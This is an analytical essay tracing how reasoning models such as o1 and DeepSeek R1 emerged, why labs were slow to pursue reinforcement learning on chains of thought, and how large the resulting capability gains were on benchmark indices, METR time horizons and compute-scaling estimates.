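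Two months before o1-preview, a second leading lab had used reinforcement learning and heavy inference to do well on competition mathematics. This partly answers Kosoy's question about where a field begins and ends, since several groups were working on the task but far fewer were working on long chains of thought in ordinary language.

DeepSeek released R1 eleven months after publishing GRPO and four months after o1-preview came out. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calls R1 a surprisingly fast replication of o1. The speed suggests that DeepSeek was well prepared, but its papers don't show whether it was already scaling up the method before OpenAI's announcement.

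Anthropic has said even less about its own work. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei called this kind of reinforcement learning new and said all companies were still spending little on it. He added, in a passage BGR quotes, that several companies could produce such models if they started from a strong pretrained one. The essay argued that DeepSeek's success didn't weaken the case for US export controls on chips, so he had a reason to present R1 as something many companies could have made. He didn't say when Anthropic began this work.

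### Meta's near miss

The best-documented near miss came from Meta in March 2024, six months before o1-preview. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them mainly on GSM8K, the grade-school problems. They compared PPO with expert iteration, which works much like STaR but starts from 96 solutions to each question. (A third method did worse.)

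| Training | One attempt, 7B | One attempt, 13B | At least one of 96 right, 7B | At least one of 96 right, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| The same, then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| The same, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| A prompt with two examples | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| The same, then PPO | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |

The best method added seven points to the smaller model's score and five to the larger's when the models had already been trained to imitate human solutions. Without that training, the gains were much larger. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 41%, though it still scored below the model trained only to imitate human solutions. GPT-4 scored 91% on the same test. A research manager seeing these results would have concluded that a better base model helped much more than reinforcement learning.

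Havrilla and colleagues blamed poor exploration: the models rarely tried anything they didn't already know how to do. The models' scores stopped improving after about 60,000 attempts and ended up at similar levels whichever algorithm or reward the researchers used. Given 96 attempts, a model that had imitated human solutions for only half as long solved 76% of the problems, close to the reinforcement-trained models. Pretraining made exploration possible, since random text would almost never contain a correct solution, but it also confined the models to familiar approaches. The researchers considered new ways of encouraging exploration fundamental to further progress, and pointed to evolutionary algorithms and Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions.

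They also came close to another remedy, skipping imitation of human solutions. More imitation made the model's answers less varied, with 2.9 distinct correct solutions per training question instead of 3.7. Reinforcement learning with PPO added seven points to the model with half the imitation training and three points to the fully trained one. R1-Zero later skipped imitation altogether. It also started from a base model at least 50 times larger, made almost 90 times as many attempts, worked on harder problems and had room for much longer answers.

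More attempts alone would probably not have made Meta's experiment succeed, because its scores had already levelled off. Meta also appears to have invested little in this line of work. The lead author was an intern at the time, and a training run took about a day.

### Four explanations for the wait

Pretraining gave surer returns. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that after GPT-3 it was obvious inside OpenAI that reaching GPT-4 through more pretraining was "absolutely critical". One such run occupies an entire data centre for months. Brown recalled that many researchers lost faith in reinforcement learning (RL) once language models had succeeded without it, and a timeline from Interconnects, a publication about AI research, labels 2023 "doubt of RL". Nair said ChatGPT's success also redirected much of OpenAI's work.

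Compute can't be the whole reason, though, because a run like R1's would have used little compute compared with GPT-4's pretraining. Experienced researchers were probably scarcer. If so, companies gave reasoning training lower priority than pretraining, which was sensible while every larger pretraining run brought a predictable improvement. This explains why they would put little effort into reasoning training better than why they would put in none.

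The second explanation is that early trials gave poor or confusing results. Havrilla and colleagues report modest gains in their own work and describe two studies from 2023 with conflicting results. Zheng Yuan and colleagues found that one round of expert iteration on GSM8K helped small models considerably and larger models less, which would discourage a company planning to scale up. Bo Shen and colleagues found that one round roughly doubled the score of StarCoder, an open programming model, from about 30% to about 60%. Nair told Latent Space that even OpenAI's first reasoning models weren't much better than existing ones because they were small, and that deciding to scale them up took conviction.

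But the result that convinced OpenAI also came from a small model, so small scale can't have been the only obstacle. Meta's researchers may have lacked the right recipe, or problems hard enough to reward long reasoning. If this explanation is right, competent people looked at the method and underestimated it, rather than ignoring it.

Third, the prerequisites may not have existed until about 2023. Nair said that the method started to work once pretraining was good enough. (The machine-made transcript reads "human training", probably a mishearing.) RLHF Book says that, according to multiple sources, reasoning training became viable only with models from about 2024. That date probably describes the open models that most researchers use, because OpenAI had the method working in 2023. If the base models weren't ready, researchers had no gains to miss before 2023, except perhaps the gains on easy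 problems that Llama 2 and Mistral-7B show. Without a clean test on an older base model, this explanation relies on the memories of people who may have failed earlier for other reasons.

The fourth explanation, that the work was under way but unpublished, is the best documented. It is Christiano's exception for private projects, and it fits OpenAI closely. McGrew said he sometimes saw academic papers and thought the researchers had rediscovered something OpenAI found long before. OpenAI had people on the problem from 2021 and a working method in 2023, so it clearly had not ignored the problem.

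There is much less evidence of secrecy at other companies. No comparable account shows Anthropic or Meta running a large reasoning programme before September 2024, and DeepMind's best-known result came from formal proofs. These companies could read the same papers, so "ignored" may be a fair description, at least for the months when they had a good enough base model. But they might have had private projects that their staff haven't described.

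The explanations are compatible if they apply to different periods and companies. OpenAI's trials in 2021 and 2022 seem to have failed, probably because its base models were too weak. From 2023 it had a working method and kept it private. The appeal of pretraining best explains why its rivals seem to have been later.

### How long was the opening?

The opening runs from when a developer could first have obtained a useful part of the gain to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. The end date is certain, but several start dates are plausible.

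| Starting point | What was available | Months until o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | STaR in print, and base models like GPT-3 | 30 |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 trained, but only OpenAI had it | 25 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 on the market | 18 |
| Some time in 2023 | Reinforcement learning working on a small model at OpenAI | 9 to 20 |

The first date is probably too early for most of what o1 achieved, because GPT-3 was too weak. The other dates imply a delay of 9 to 25 months. About a year and a half is a reasonable central estimate, but the true delay depends on how GPT-4's base model would have responded to reasoning training.

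OpenAI didn't neglect the method for all of that time. If the opening began in August 2022, OpenAI had the method working 5 to 16 months later, depending on when in 2023 it succeeded, and spent the remaining 9 to 20 months scaling it and preparing a release. If the opening began only when the small model worked, the whole period was development. Some delay of this kind is normal even for an obvious improvement. McGrew said OpenAI already wanted its reasoning models to use tools, such as web search, while it was training o1, but it didn't release one that could until about half a year after o1-preview.

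OpenAI's rivals probably had less time to act, because their base models arrived later. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and each company reported benchmark results that matched or beat GPT-4's. If reasoning training needed a base model of that quality, Google had about nine months before o1-preview and Anthropic about six. If a weaker model would have been enough, both had longer.

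## How big was the gain, and did it arrive in a step?

How much a delay of a year and a half matters depends on how large a gain developers were missing. A few extra points on one exam would hardly matter, but a gain equivalent to a training run ten times as large would.

### What o1 scored

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published results for GPT-4o, o1-preview and the full o1. Customers could use o1-preview that day, and OpenAI released the full o1 in December. The table gives scores without voting among repeated attempts.

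| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

On the AIME, o1 solved about 11 of the 15 questions and GPT-4o fewer than two. (OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table.) On Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for thinking time, so the gains include the effect of extra inference.

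The gains also varied widely. o1 gained 65 points on AIME but fewer than three on MMLU, where it scored below o1-preview. Within GPQA, it gained 33 points in physics but fewer than eight in biology. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

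Part of this variation comes from the tests. Any test separates models well only over a limited range of ability, because below that range they all fail and above it they all pass. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every six months, and each rise quadruples the odds of a correct answer. If its score starts at 10%, its next four scores will be 31%, 64%, 88% and 97%. The score rises 33 points in one six-month period and nine in another, although ability rises equally in both.

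For o1, the AIME fell in the steep part of that range. OpenAI used it because the best models already scored too high on MATH and GSM8K for those tests to be useful in comparing them. That was sensible, but it meant the headline result came from a test on which GPT-4o had almost all the points left to gain. The same improvement could have looked small on a much harder test. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scores 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder.

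### The gain in units of training compute

One way around the problem is to convert the gain into compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

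GPT-4o's training compute was about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so matching o1 through pretraining would have taken nine times as much, or about 3.4 × 10^26. In the same data, OpenAI's training compute grew about 68-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, or tenfold every year and a half. At that pace, a ninefold gain equals almost a year and a half of growth in pretraining. However, the GPT-4o figure is estimated from benchmark scores because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real one, so the calculation is partly circular if the curve relies on that estimate.

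Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a mock AIME and the hardest MATH questions, and with several versions of o1 and o3. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1, meaning no gain, to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI thinks that, at least on these tests, this is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. The estimate is roughly in line with the better techniques in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey, although many of those helped on only one or two tests.

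Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought, so the effect of training can be separated from that of longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain in multiplicative terms, so a tenfold total means a factor of roughly 3.2 from each. The split isn't clean, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

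The split also affects whether the gain was large for its cost. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute used to train these models. If we credit that training with the whole tenfold gain, it replaced nine extra pretraining runs with at most a fifth of the compute of one, a return of at least 45 to 1. But half of the gain came from longer thinking, which the developer or the customer pays for again with every answer. The training half replaced about 2.2 extra runs, so its return was about 11 to 1 if it took 20% of a run's compute and about 43 to 1 if it took 5%. The lower figure is close to the tenfold return that Christiano said wouldn't surprise him, and the higher one is well above it. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

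Reasoning models outperformed their conventional counterparts on most of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI could compare them. The average improvement was essentially zero on about 10% of the benchmarks and more than five percentage points on most of the others. The tests with little or no gain included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction, which are harder to grade automatically or to train for than mathematics. But ease of grading doesn't explain all the differences. Reasoning models did notably better on one test that involves images, and on a test of open-ended creative answers several of them beat GPT-4.5, a conventional OpenAI model that probably had more training compute.

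The estimate of ten has other weaknesses, which Epoch AI lists at length.

- The model pairs are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.
- The method ignores other improvements. Newer GPT models also had better pretraining methods, and the fitted curve credits all of their progress to compute. That makes compute look too powerful and the gain from reasoning too small.
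- The largest gains are hypothetical, because there may not be enough text in the world for a pretraining run many times larger than today's.
- The tests mostly have short, checkable answers, which is where reasoning models do best. The average gain in ordinary work could be much lower.

### How far ahead of trend was it?

A gain equivalent to ten times the compute can still arrive gradually if it is spread over several releases. To tell whether this one did, we need a measure with a trend to compare it against. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

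On the version in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, scored 130.0, a rise of 3.3 points a year. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. O1-mini scored higher, at 136.4. At the earlier rate, the best score on that date would have been about 130.8, so o1-mini was 5.7 points above the trend, or 1.7 years of progress at that rate.

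Three other trends give shorter leads. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the records from December 2021 to December 2025, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. In September 2026, it published another fit, to a revised version of the index, in which the best non-reasoning models gained about 6.4 points a year. The table also covers the full o1, because OpenAI was already reporting its results in September 2024.

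| Earlier trend | Points a year | Expected on 12 September 2024 | Lead of o1-mini | Lead of o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 130.8 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 132.6 | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| All records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 131.9 | 6 months | 1 year |
| All records after April 2024 | 15.5 | 133.6 | 2 months | 4 months |

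The lead of o1-mini is nearly ten times as long on the first baseline as on the last. The last baseline makes o1 look ordinary, but it could not have been drawn on 11 September 2024, because it is fitted to data that include o1, o3 and GPT-5. This means o1 is being compared with a trend that already includes the gains from reasoning models.

The slowest baseline uses only models that were already public, but it relies on two scores from an unusually slow period. By comparison, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5, from a year earlier, by about seven points. The rate of 8.3 covers a longer period and is probably the fairest of the four, although the 2022 scores are very uncertain and Epoch AI chose the dividing date after seeing all the data. On that baseline, o1-mini was about half a year ahead and the full o1 about a year ahead.

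Nobody was following this scale in 2024, because GPT-5, which fixes one end of it, came out in August 2025. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 130.8 to 138.0, and the lower end equals the score the slowest trend would have given the best model. In the September 2026 fit, o1-mini also falls within the range Epoch AI would have expected for the next record-setting conventional model.

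AI Impacts set its threshold for a discontinuity at about ten years of progress arriving at once. The longest lead in the table, 3.2 years, is about a third of that. Christiano put the self-taught successor to AlphaGo about ten years ahead of the trend in Go, so o1 was a much smaller surprise by this measure. A ten-year step at 3.3 points a year would have put o1-mini at about 164, higher than any model on the index had scored by mid-August 2026. But ten years is a demanding threshold for a field with only a few years of measurements, and a one-year jump can matter a great deal commercially.

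### A bend in the spring or a jump in September

Epoch AI's fit of two joined lines puts the start of the faster rate at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval ends before o1-preview came out, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

But the method requires the lines to join, so it can't represent a jump. If the real pattern were a jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress, the fit would place the bend earlier, so that the steeper line could reach the new level by then. Epoch AI's September 2026 fit has separate lines for reasoning models and other models. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A bend that winter with no jump and a jump of 4.7 points in September are therefore nearly the same description of the data.

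Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, some of which allowed a jump. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, tested how well it predicted the following months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated this. They did this for the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

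Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on all of these except WeirdML. In those fits, reasoning models made a one-off jump and also improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish a jump. On WeirdML a single straight line fitted best, although only about a year of earlier data was available. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's.

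### METR's time horizons and the forecasters

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's data include time horizons from METR's original set of tasks, which METR has since revised.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Time horizon (minutes) |
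|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | No | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 |

There is no step at o1-preview. Between GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every eight months. At that rate, the best model in September 2024 would have had a horizon of about 23 minutes, and o1-preview's was 22. Six weeks later, a conventional model from Anthropic passed it. OpenAI's models did jump, from nine minutes with GPT-4o to 22 with o1-preview, but Anthropic had already made most of that gain without a reasoning model.

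The rate clearly changed, though. From June 2024 to November 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every four months. The tasks are mainly in software, and the intervals are wide, with Claude Opus 4.5's running from under two hours to over 20.

Forecasters reacted mildly at first. After o3, the Metaculus date for strong AGI moved by only about a year. The faster rate was still surprising specialists more than a year later. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The record was then about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called her forecasts much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally,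 since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The speed of improvement surprised her more than any one model did.

### Following the index to November 2026

Later scores can separate a step from a change of slope. After a pure step, the gap between the new trend line and the old one stays the same, but if the slope has increased, the gap keeps growing.

The gain kept growing. In Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, more than twice the rate of the best non-reasoning models. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set the record at 162.5. The old trend line, extended more than a year beyond its data, would have reached about 144. About five of the 19 points between them were already there when o1-mini came out, and faster progress afterwards added the other 14. Reasoning models therefore brought at most a small jump, followed by much faster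 progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have been another step. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 was reported at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), about six points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which had reached about 168. o1-mini had been four points above the non-reasoning line, but that put it eight months ahead of the line, compared with about five months for Fable 5.2. The two leads may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

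METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since around October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic opened its internal records for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, progress accelerates when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, whereas the public models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate.

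The same could be true of o1. OpenAI had the method working on a small model in 2023 and spent the following months scaling it up. If OpenAI released index scores for its internal models from that period, they might show that the September 2024 jump was gradual progress that outsiders couldn't see. This is Christiano's exception for secrecy, and the Anthropic case suggests that the exception is legitimate.

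### Other explanations for the faster rate

Other things besides reasoning training changed in 2024. Epoch AI points out that companies began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought within the same few months, so the index can't separate their effects. Training runs were also growing, and competitors were releasing models more often. More frequent releases can make progress look faster because each improvement becomes public sooner, but Epoch AI found a similar acceleration after adjusting for this.

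The best evidence that reasoning training contributed to the gain comes from models that share a base. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the revised index, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, scores 139.7. The true gain may be larger because, according to Epoch AI, V3 had already learned partly from an earlier version of R1. Pretraining alone achieved less, as GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, only a point above o1-mini's score from five months earlier.

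These comparisons don't rule out some contribution from better pretraining, which may have helped every model. Perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text before any post-training, is one way to check. OpenAI published a history of its own models' perplexity in November 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. If perplexity improved steadily through 2024, that would strengthen the case that the acceleration came from post-training and inference.

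AI systems that help with AI research are a plausible cause of the most recent progress. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that they account for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. But they can't explain much of the progress in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, rising to 46% by October. Models from late 2024 would have done far worse.

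The scale may also exaggerate the change. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the assumptions of the statistical model determine how far apart scores are. A gain of five points at 130 may not be the same improvement as five points at 150, so a straight line on the index could be a curve on another reasonable scale. The post adds that benchmarks depend on the models they measure. Researchers tend to write new tests for whatever current models are starting to do, and since 2024 that has largely meant mathematics and programming.

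Measurements from outside those areas are less impressive. METR published an updated set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He writes that, in OpenAI's internal data, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam's comparison covers only a few months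 at one company, but it fits the pattern of 2024, when o1 gained 65 points on a mathematics exam but people didn't prefer its preview version for some ordinary writing.

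## How were the gains captured after the first release?

Rivals caught up quickly. Ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek put a reasoning model on its website for anyone to try, and five more developers followed within the next hundred days. The table lists each main developer's first general-purpose reasoning model and its announcement date.

| Developer | Model | Date | Months after o1-preview |
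|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview (Qwen family) | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
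| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 18.8 |

How long OpenAI led depends on what counts as catching up. It had the only public reasoning model for a little over two months, until R1-Lite-Preview appeared. But that was a trial version, and the better comparison is between the full R1 and the full o1. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the same day as Kimi k1.5, and beat the AIME score that OpenAI had published for o1 in September. By that comparison, OpenAI led for about four months counting from its announcement, or six weeks counting from the day customers could use the full o1.

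OpenAI's private lead was longer, since it had the method working on a small model in 2023. Some of the followers had probably started before September 2024, and just knowing that the method worked may have helped others. The release dates can't separate these two explanations.

### Why it was cheap to follow

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1, explains why so many companies could follow at once. He describes a curve of capability against training cost. Developers climb the curve by spending more, and engineering improvements shift it so that the same capability costs less. He said companies regularly find such improvements, most of which cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and occasionally one by about 10. Developers also change what they scale up from time to time. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024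 they began scaling reinforcement learning on chains of thought as well.

Amodei said that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains at what he called a "crossover point", when companies had only just begun to scale up the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same improvement, the early increases are much cheaper than the later ones. Going from $100,000 to $1 million costs $900,000, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million for a similar gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reported about $6 million for V3. A $1 million reinforcement learning run is a small addition to either figure, so any company with a strong pretrained model could afford one.

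His figures are also weak evidence that the new stage was easier to copy than the old one. He judged DeepSeek-V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. R1, which was built on V3, matched o1 after only about four months.

Amodei expected the crossover to be brief, because companies were already working to raise spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He expected fewer of them to be able to keep up after that. The record of later entrants partly supports this. Meta, which had published its near miss with reinforcement learning in March 2024, did not release Muse Spark until April 2026, after spending nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described a model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index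 the same month. Companies could still enter the field in 2026, but reaching the front of it was harder than in the winter of 2024–25.

### From o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI used its head start to scale up. When it launched o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. Epoch AI interprets this as compute for reasoning training alone, as on the o1 chart. Its reason is that the first point on the curve has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores about 25%, which a model could hardly do with so little compute in total. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1.

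In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". That total was growing about fourfold a year, and reasoning training could then grow no faster. Epoch AI added that progress in reasoning models might slow too.

A simple calculation reproduces the forecast. Suppose reasoning training began 2025 at Epoch AI's estimate for R1, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest runs used about 10^26, a gap of nearly 170-fold. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, the gap shrinks 250-fold a year and closes in about 11 months. The starting point may have been lower. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement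 learning for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its base model's pretraining compute, against Epoch AI's 20% for R1. From that lower start, the gap takes about 15 months to close. The limit would therefore have arrived between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

xAI seems to have scaled reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining sooner than other companies. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. A chart in the launch video suggested that reinforcement learning now took as much compute as pretraining. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* likewise describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", and mentions a sixfold improvement in training efficiency.

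Two other claims from the launch are easy to confuse with these. According to R&D World, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said that the company had used ten times more compute on reinforcement learning than had gone into any rival model, but outsiders could not check this. Elon Musk claimed a hundredfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 4, but he was referring to training in general.

If Grok 4's reinforcement learning did use as much compute as its pretraining, then Grok 3's used about a tenth as much as pretraining. The tenfold increase raised total training compute from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute, so the total less than doubled. Another tenfold increase would raise it from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute.

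The other leading developers say little about their own figures. According to the title of a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 probably wouldn't. OpenAI was evidently still getting large gains after pretraining without a record-sized run. By August 2026 it had a bigger run planned, which it evidently thought was worth paying for. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, because of signs of dangerous hacking ability in an unreleased model.

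Spending grew at about the rate Epoch AI had expected once the easy growth ended. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't measure how fast spending on reinforcement learning grew. But a company can't keep increasing one part of its compute budget tenfold every few months if the whole budget grows only fourfold a year.

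### What a tenfold increase buys

The best-known estimate of the returns comes from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts, which each cover about a hundredfold range of compute, though the axes don't give amounts. Over that range, extra inference raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute, compared with 100 times for inference.

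The o3 chart is consistent with this. Over a ten-thousandfold range of training compute, the score rises from about 26% to 88%. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about three times more inference. He checked it against OpenAI's comparisons of later models, in which o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. The second comparison is weak support, because it fits the rule only if OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning on GPT-5 as on o3, and the rule itself is the only reason to think it did.

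Ord thinks poor returns are unsurprising. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reasoning training, it may write thousands of tokens and get a single score at the end. He estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

Companies still found it worth doing, because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. The table extends Ord's arithmetic, taking pretraining compute as 1.

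| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row adds about 15 points to a test like the AIME. The step from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 9% to the cost of training and saves a company from tripling the cost of every answer. The step from 1 to 10 brings the same benefit but multiplies the cost of training by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that no company could repeat this. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

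Ord also estimated that matching the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each of those jumps used about 100 times more pretraining compute. The millionfold figure is his least secure, because it comes from squaring another estimate, that replacing a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Jones's Hex experiments gave about 225 instead of 1,000, which would lower the millionfold figure to roughly 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's estimate. That increase would still be far too expensive for any company.

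### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, studied the returns by experiment in the same month. They spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time training models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

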